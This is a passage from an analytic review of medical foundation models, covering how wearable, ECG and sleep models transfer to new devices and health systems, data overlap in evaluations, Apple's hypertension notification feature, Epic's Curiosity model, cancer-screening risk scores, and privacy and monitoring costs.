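| What Pulse-PPG predicts | Setting | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Laboratory, 15 people | 0.969 | 0.985 |
| Stress | Everyday life | 0.569 | 0.591 |
| Activity (two classes) | Everyday life | 0.872 | 0.920 |
| High blood pressure | Clinic, 219 people | 0.797 | 0.826 |
| Sleep disturbance | Clinic, 146 people | 0.444 | 0.624 |

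Pulse-PPG detected stress almost perfectly in the laboratory but barely better than chance in everyday life. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the model recognized activity well from the same everyday recordings. The stress labels probably matter too. Researchers know when they are putting someone under stress in a laboratory, but in everyday life they rely on people's own reports, which may come late or cover a mixture of calm and stressful minutes.

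The everyday tests used new people but the same study and watches as the pretraining, so only the other four datasets test a change of device. Saha and colleagues compared Pulse-PPG with PaPaGei and with a rule that always gives the most common or average answer, but they didn't train a supervised baseline, so we can't tell how much pretraining helped.

In *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that tested EEG models, transferred a model in the other direction, from hospital recordings to a wearable. They pretrained it on 3.4 million ten-second pairs of pulse and ECG recordings from two hospital datasets. In each pair, they hid some stretches of the ECG and the complementary stretches of the pulse wave, and the model had to fill in both. It therefore had to learn how the two signals relate, and it can later work with only one of them.

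Using the pulse alone, the model distinguished normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and extra beats with an AUROC of 0.956 on recordings from the Simband, an experimental wristband. On Brazilian ECGs, it scored 0.974 at distinguishing normal rhythm and four abnormalities, close to the 0.978 of the specialist model ECG-FM. These results are encouraging for a model whose pretrained weights stayed fixed, but the wristband dataset has only 876 recordings. All the competing models were also pretrained, so a small supervised network might have done as well.

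### Another company's watch

*HiPPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test across watchmakers. The team, which includes employees of the phone and watch maker OPPO, pretrained a pulse model on four million smartwatch recordings from about 202,000 people. They then tested it on PPG-DaLiA, a public dataset of 15 people who wore a different wristband.

The model's average heart rate error was 7.65 beats a minute, compared with 8.18 for the next best method. That difference is small compared with the spread of more than three beats in each method's results. Watches already measure heart rate without a foundation model, so the test is also weak evidence about whether disease predictions would transfer.

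The next best method was the one Apple used to pretrain its pulse model. Apple hasn't released that model, so Wang and colleagues presumably applied the method to their own recordings. Their result is therefore evidence only about the method.

SensorFM's developers tested it on separate groups of people, but this doesn't show whether it works on another maker's device. Another maker's watch may lack some of SensorFM's 34 measures or calculate them differently.

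### SleepFM in other health systems

Sleep laboratories record brain activity, eye movements, heart rhythm, muscle activity and breathing through the night, but they don't all use the same sensors. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) presents SleepFM, a model designed to accept whatever channels are available. The researchers pretrained it on 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people by having it match each type of signal to the others from the same stretch of sleep.

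The researchers kept one dataset, the Sleep Heart Health Study, out of pretraining. They then trained new classifiers for six cardiovascular outcomes on 3,291 of its participants and tested them on another 2,000. They report strong results, but few sleep clinics could supply thousands of patients with known outcomes to train on.

SleepFM was also tested on identifying sleep stages in two datasets that it had not trained on. The measure was F1, which balances precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. SleepFM scored 0.68 on a Danish dataset, better than three competing models, but only 0.55 on a Dutch one. Its average scores were between 0.70 and 0.78 on the datasets that had supplied training examples. Training on several datasets instead of one raised F1 by about 0.1, so varied training data seems to help with new clinics.

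The most informative test came later. Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, compared the original model with its successor on 939 conditions that patients might develop within six years. They tested both at Stanford, which had supplied pretraining data, and in a second health system that neither model had seen. The scores are C-indexes, which can be read much like AUROC:

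| Average C-index | Stanford | Unseen health system |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | 0.683 | 0.665 |
| The same facts plus 480 standard sleep measurements | 0.710 | 0.677 |
| SleepFM | 0.709 | 0.676 |
| SleepFM-2 | 0.721 | 0.706 |

SleepFM's lead over age, sex and BMI fell from 0.026 at Stanford to 0.011 in the unseen system, while SleepFM-2's lead was 0.038 at Stanford and 0.041 in the unseen system. SleepFM-2's lead over the standard sleep measurements also grew, from 0.011 to 0.029, though those scores came from slightly different sets of patients. A comparison at Stanford alone would have made SleepFM-2 look like a minor improvement over SleepFM.

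SleepFM-2 had more than three times as much pretraining data as the original SleepFM, but it also had a new design and was trained to fill in hidden signals as well as match signals. It is about half the original's size, so its better transfer didn't come from more parameters. The researchers trained new classifiers in each health system rather than applying one trained at Stanford unchanged, so it is not known how well SleepFM-2 would predict disease without local labels.

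Patients in both systems had also been referred for a sleep study. A model from the Cleveland Clinic offers some evidence about a broader population. In *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, Bilal, Araujo and colleagues (2026) trained it on sleep technologists' labels and used its outputs to sort patients into five risk groups. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate in the highest-risk group was 2.71 times that of the lowest at the clinic, but 1.58 times in the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recruited from the general population. For heart failure, the ratio was 1.67 at the clinic and 2.13 in the outside study. The margins of error are wide in both comparisons, so either difference could be due to chance.

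### From the sleep laboratory to wearables

Thapa, Sun and colleagues also tested SleepFM-2 on wearable sensors, again keeping its weights fixed and training new classifiers. Its F1 for sleep staging was 0.721 and 0.645 in two headband datasets, 0.746 with in-ear electrodes and 0.531 with a wrist pulse sensor. The same network without pretraining scored between 0.175 and 0.514. At the low end it had learned almost nothing, so a smaller network or simple measurements might have been a stronger baseline.

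The team then tested SleepFM-2 on wrist-movement data, which was not in its training data. Breathing and heartbeats move the wrist slightly, so they extracted approximate breathing and heart signals from the accelerometer and fed them into the model's usual channels. On 388 outcomes in UK Biobank, SleepFM-2 had an average C-index of 0.687, compared with 0.688 for two models pretrained on UK Biobank's own movement data.

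A model trained on laboratory recordings did as well as models built for the sensor, but all the models also received age, sex and BMI, which may account for much of their accuracy. The EEG and pulse devices in these tests were research equipment, so the results may not apply to consumer products.

### Which dataset did this ECG come from?

A model's outputs can show signs that it may not transfer well. In *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, Filice, De Rose and colleagues (2026) ran ECGs from Germany, Brazil, the United States and China through several pretrained models. For each ECG, they looked at the ten others with the most similar outputs. Ideally, these would share the patient's diagnosis and come from a mixture of datasets.

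The table shows the results for atrial fibrillation, which three of the datasets covered. The last column shows how well a simple classifier detected it in the Chinese dataset:

| Model | Similar ECGs with the same diagnosis | Similar ECGs from the same dataset | F1 in the Chinese dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 88% | 72% | 0.93 |
| ECG-FM | 86% | 76% | 0.92 |
| HuBERT-ECG (small) | 65% | 91% | 0.84 |
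| ECG-JEPA | 57% | 100% | 0.75 |

ECG-JEPA's outputs identified the source of an ECG perfectly but barely separated patients with atrial fibrillation from the rest. If one hospital treats many patients with atrial fibrillation, a classifier trained on such outputs might learn to recognise that hospital's machines instead of the disease. It might also misclassify ECGs from a new hospital, because their outputs could be unlike any in its training data.

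However, Filice and colleagues trained and tested each classifier within a single dataset, so they didn't measure performance at a new hospital. ECGFounder also had an advantage because it was pretrained on diagnostic labels. Fine-tuning may fix much of the problem, since ECG-JEPA performed slightly better than ECGFounder on adults' ECGs after the Oldenburg team fine-tuned both. The warning therefore matters most to a hospital that plans to keep a model's weights fixed.

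### From twelve leads to one

A hospital ECG has 12 leads, while a smartwatch usually records just one, similar to the one that cardiologists call lead I. Lewis, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-ECG-FM*, measured what this loses. Their model, developed at Apple, learned from 720,000 ECGs in MIMIC-IV by matching them to patients' clinical reports. They then fitted linear probes on datasets from other hospitals:

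| AUROC | 12 leads | Lead I only |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 diagnoses | 0.936 | 0.869 |
| Abnormal rhythms | 0.969 | 0.936 |
| Heart attack | 0.944 | 0.810 |
| Structural heart disease | 0.834 | 0.788 |

One ECG lead is often enough to detect an abnormal rhythm, because the rhythm affects the timing of the signal in many leads at once. A heart attack damages a particular region of the heart, and the damage may show up only in certain leads.

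Pretraining on 12 leads can even hurt performance when only one lead is available. With lead I, a network with random weights averaged an AUROC of 0.764, while MERL, an earlier pretrained model, scored 0.635. ECGFounder scored 0.862, almost as high as Apple's model.

Lewis and colleagues took their single leads from hospital ECGs, which technicians record with electrodes stuck to the skin, so a real watch recording would probably be noisier. The pretraining patients were also all in hospital or an emergency department, with a median age of 58, so accuracy could differ in younger, healthier watch wearers.

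### When test data overlap with pretraining data

Pretraining and test data often overlap in these studies, though there is no reliable figure for the whole field. Filice and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models had trained on some of the test datasets, and they could not find an open ECG dataset that avoided the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the pretraining data of PaPaGei, ECG-FM and another competitor overlapped with their test sets. Lewis and colleagues left three competitors out of their tests on MIMIC because those models had pretrained on every ECG in the dataset, including those of the test patients.

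Keeping test patients out of the training data doesn't show whether a model works in a new setting. Liu's model detected high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.877 in patients it had not seen, but they came from MIMIC-III, one of its two pretraining sources. Wang and colleagues tested blood pressure predictions on new people from the same home study that had supplied some of their pretraining data. Comet and Aether were also tested on new patients in a setting the models had been trained on.

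Pretraining on unlabelled recordings from the test hospital doesn't show the model the correct labels, so it may inflate scores only slightly. Measuring the effect would require pretraining the same model with and without those recordings, and none of these studies did that. A hospital considering one of these models can avoid the overlap by testing the model on the hospital's own recordings, as long as the developers never had access to them.

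## Has any of this improved patient care?

No trial appears to have shown that a record model or a signal model improved patients' health. None of the 53 studies of record models that Guo, Arciniegas and colleagues reviewed described a model in use at a hospital. The closest case is an Apple Watch feature that uses a pretrained signal model to warn people who may have high blood pressure. Regulators have cleared it, but its studies measured how many cases it catches rather than what happened to people afterwards.

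### From a better ranking to a benefit

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital, 20 of them will return with heart failure, and a nurse has time to phone 50. An old model and a new one put the same 50 patients at the top of the list, including ten of the 20. They differ only in where they rank the other ten:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Future returns among the 50 patients called | 10 | 10 |
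| Patients who won't return but rank above each of the other ten, on average | 510 | 275 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, out of 19,600 | 5,300 | 2,950 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.85 |

An improvement of 0.12 is larger than most of the pretraining gains in earlier sections, but the nurse still calls the same people. The new model would help only if she could call several hundred people.

The benefit also depends on how often a call prevents a return. If calls prevent one return in five, the caller prevents two returns with either model. Calls that prevented two in five would double the benefit without any change to the model.

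A hospital therefore needs a threshold its staff can act on, an action that helps patients who score above it, and a routine that gets the warning to the right person in time. It then has to measure whether patients do better. A much simpler model has done more of this than any foundation model. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a study of 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals that use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score based on 31 variables such as vital signs, test results and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and, when it passes 60, sends an alert to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team.

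After the hospitals introduced the alerts, the team assessed 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Part of that fall seems to reflect differences between the earlier and later patients, because adjusting for risk shrinks the reduction in the odds of death from 24% to 18%.

Even the adjusted fall in deaths is surprisingly large, at about three per 100 high-risk patients, given that the team assessed only 12 more per 100. If the extra assessments accounted for the whole fall, more than a quarter of them would have had to prevent a death. The team may also have reached other patients sooner, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other improvements in care.

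### Apple's hypertension notifications

The Apple Watch feature is essentially a linear probe. Apple (2025) describes how it works:

1. The watch records 60 seconds of pulse wave about every two hours, when the wearer is sitting still.
2. A neural network, pretrained without any blood pressure data, summarises each recording.
3. Linear models turn each summary into a risk score.
4. The phone averages the scores over 30 days, leaving out sleep, and notifies the wearer if the average passes a threshold.

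According to the US FDA's clearance summary (2025), Apple pretrained the network on data from more than 86,000 people and developed the linear models using home blood pressure readings from about 9,800 people. The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025 for adults not diagnosed with high blood pressure.

Apple tested it on 1,863 people, who also measured their blood pressure at home for 30 days:

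| Average blood pressure at home | People | Notified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 46 (5%) |
| Elevated, but below hypertension | 308 | 53 (17%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 (30%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 151 (54%) |

Of the 340 people notified, 241 (71%) had hypertension. The feature missed another 344 people with hypertension, including 130 with the more severe stage 2. Apple chose a threshold that keeps false alarms low but misses most cases. According to Japan's regulator, the PMDA, Apple had to meet goals of detecting at least 30% of cases and not notifying at least 90% of people without hypertension.

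False alarms add up because the watch checks again every 30 days. In a smaller study of people without hypertension, about 14% received at least one notification over six 30-day periods, compared with 8% over one period in the main study.

Apple (2025) expected to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in the first year. If the main study's ratio of false to correct notifications holds, about 400,000 people without hypertension would also be notified. Apple points out that many of the false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who might benefit from seeing a doctor.

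People who receive no notification may be a bigger concern. In a *JAMA* study reported by ConsultantLive, Bress and colleagues combined the feature's accuracy with data from a survey representing 127 million American adults. For people aged 60 or over, a notification raises the probability of hypertension from 45% to 81%, but not receiving one lowers it only to 34%. For people under 30, the probability starts at 14%, rising to 47% with a notification and falling to 10% without one.

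These age figures match what you get by applying the feature's overall accuracy to every age group. In Apple's study, though, the feature caught a smaller share of cases and raised fewer false alarms in people under 60, so the true figures probably differ somewhat.

The AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (2026) warns of needless anxiety and false reassurance, but accepts that the feature may prompt some people to seek care. Apple tells users during set-up that the feature won't catch every case, and asks anyone who gets a notification to take cuff readings for seven days and show them to a doctor. According to University of Utah Health (2026), Bress's team also recommends confirming the result with a cuff, and plans to estimate how many people in different groups would get wrong results.

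None of these studies measured whether people who were notified went on to get treatment, lower their blood pressure or avoid a stroke. The clearance summary also doesn't compare the feature with a network trained only on labelled data or with a short questionnaire, so the studies don't show what pretraining contributed. In Google's tests of SensorFM, age, sex, race and BMI alone predicted high blood pressure almost as well as the watch data did. Apple's model doesn't appear to use such information yet, but the FDA has already agreed to let Apple add it, or retrain the model, if tests show the new version is no worse.

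### Epic's Comet, now called Curiosity

Epic now calls Comet and its successors Curiosity. Researchers at health systems that contribute data have been able to test the models in a virtual lab since February 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), 20 organisations were validating Curiosity in August, and Epic planned to build it into its records software in March 2027. Epic promises to evaluate each use separately before Curiosity becomes part of daily care.

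The most clinically specific test so far is *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model*. It used Curiosity to predict which of 3,000 adults sent home from emergency departments with abdominal pain in 2022 would return within 30 days and need admission. About 4% did. Curiosity had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for XGBoost, and an AUPRC of 0.37, compared with 0.13.

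That is a large lead, and the question is useful because a doctor might keep a high-risk patient longer or arrange an early check-up. But the study used only past records, so no doctor saw the predictions and they didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers also tested on patients from Cosmos, the hospital network that supplied the training data, though they excluded anyone in the training set.

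Epic wants to do more than rank patients by risk. Its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that Curiosity could suggest possible answers for a patient even when no published study exists. This is risky for questions about treatment. Patients who take insulin for type 2 diabetes often have more complications than those who take metformin, partly because doctors tend to prescribe insulin when the disease is more advanced. A model trained on their records could correctly predict more complications after insulin, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that insulin causes them. Epic's head of research, Seth Hain, seems aware of the problem. The summary of his NEJM AI interview, *Epic’s Approach to AI with Seth Hain* (2026), calls it essential to understand causality and not just correlation.

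### Could records improve cancer screening?

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* comes closer to a clinical decision than most studies of record models, because it compares risk scores with criteria that doctors already use or are testing. The researchers used data from All of Us, an American research programme. For each criterion, they used XGBoost to select as many people as met the criterion, then compared the cancer rates in the two groups.

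Their measure, lift, is the cancer rate in the selected group divided by the rate in everyone. Multiplying lift by the share of people selected gives the approximate share of future cases that each method would include:

| Cancer and criterion | People selected | Cases included by the criterion | Cases included by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast: age 40 to 74 | 64% | 84% | 92% |
| Colorectal: age 45 or over | 64% | 89% | 88% |
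| Lung: smoking history and age 50 to 80 | 23% | 60% | 66% |
| Breast: inherited BRCA mutation | 0.4% | 2% | 9% |
| Pancreatic: inherited mutation | 1% | 5% | 15% |

XGBoost was much better than rare mutations at identifying a small high-risk group, but it was only slightly better or no better than the age and smoking rules that guide routine screening.

Some of its success may not help doctors much. The breast cancer model relied heavily on codes for very early breast cancer and for a missing breast, so it was partly identifying women whose doctors already knew they were at risk. The researchers used the same 211,279 people without cancer as the comparison group for every cancer. That group apparently included both sexes, so a model could improve its breast cancer predictions just by recognising women from their other diagnoses.

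All the results in that table come from XGBoost with diagnosis codes alone, not from foundation models. The researchers tested the health-record foundation models CEHR-GPT and MOTOR separately and compared only their AUROCs. For predicting pancreatic cancer three years ahead, MOTOR scored 0.845 and XGBoost scored 0.732 with drugs, procedures and demographics added to the diagnosis codes, but MOTOR also had laboratory results. For ovarian cancer, their scores were almost equal, at 0.860 and 0.856.

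The researchers expect foundation models to select high-risk groups better too, but they have not tested this yet. They plan to use past records to estimate how many scans and false alarms each threshold would cause. They warn that screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient, so a better risk score does not guarantee longer or healthier lives.

### What did SensorFM's clinicians rate?

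Narayanswamy and colleagues tested SensorFM as a source of information for an AI health assistant. They had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write three health summaries for each of 31 profiles of real people. The first used the person's demographics and daily watch statistics. The second added SensorFM's predictions, such as whether the person probably had high blood pressure, and the third replaced those predictions with the true answers. Four clinicians, who didn't know which summary was which, rated each one on five criteria, including relevance, personalisation and potential harm, for a total of 1,860 ratings.

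The clinicians rated summaries with SensorFM's predictions higher than those with only the basic data. They showed no statistically significant preference between summaries with the predictions and those with the true answers. Narayanswamy and colleagues infer that the predictions are about as useful as the true answers.

It could also mean that the ratings don't detect errors well. SensorFM's average AUROC for heart, lung and metabolic conditions was only 0.72, so some of its predictions were probably wrong, and a summary can read well even if it includes a false warning about diabetes. The ratings measure the quality of the text, and nobody tested whether the summaries changed what people did or improved their health. The clinicians also couldn't ask follow-up questions, as they would in a real consultation.

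### Privacy and access

Many developers of record models don't release the models' weights, partly because a model might reproduce parts of its training data. Removing names and addresses doesn't fully solve this. Someone who knows a few unusual facts about a patient, such as a rare operation and its date, could enter them and see whether the model adds a diagnosis the patient has kept private.

Researchers can test whether a model has memorised patient records by giving it the first part of a training patient's record and checking how often it produces the real continuation. They need to run the same test on similar patients who were not in the training data, because a model can predict some continuations, such as diabetes after metformin, from general medical patterns. If it predicts a rare diagnosis only for patients it trained on, it has probably memorised their records. Repeated training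 on the same data tends to make language models memorise more, and the largest Comet model made about twelve passes through its data.

Epic (2026) responds that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information. Epic also keeps the model inside Cosmos, which protects patients but prevents most outside researchers from checking Epic's results. CLMBR is an exception because Stanford shares the model's weights with researchers, which helps explain why so many tests at other hospitals use it.

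In England, the dispute has been about permission as well as secrecy. Researchers trained a model called Foresight on the de-identified health records of about 57 million people. In 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that the project used family doctors' data that the health service had collected for Covid-19 research, and that nobody had consulted them. NHS England replied that the work was for Covid-19 research and that the data stayed within its secure computing system, but it paused the project in June while it investigated the complaint.

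### Running and monitoring a model

A hospital that runs a model also has to pay for computing. Even with Solo and colleagues' faster code, simulating one patient's possible futures takes about 14 seconds on a data-centre graphics chip. Updating predictions for 300 inpatients every 15 minutes, as the Epic Deterioration Index does, would keep four or five such chips busy all day. Updating them once a day would take just over an hour on a single chip. A linear probe or XGBoost would need far less computing time.

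Staff time may well cost more than the chips. Staff have to map new codes, check that data arrive on time, and collect outcomes to recalibrate the predicted risks, which can be badly off when there are few labels. Duke-Margolis (2026) identifies gaps in how health systems track and monitor clinical AI tools. Epic offers open-source tools for testing models locally and monitoring them, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but each hospital still has to decide what to do when accuracy drops.

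Monitoring also gets harder if a model works. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, and doctors respond with treatment that halves that risk. Only 10% die, so the model appears to overestimate the danger. If the hospital then recalibrates it to predict 10%, similar patients may fall below the alert threshold and miss the treatment. Introducing the alerts on randomly chosen wards first would avoid this confusion, because the hospital could check the predictions against deaths on the wards without alerts. Comparing the two groups of wards would also show whether the alerts save lives.
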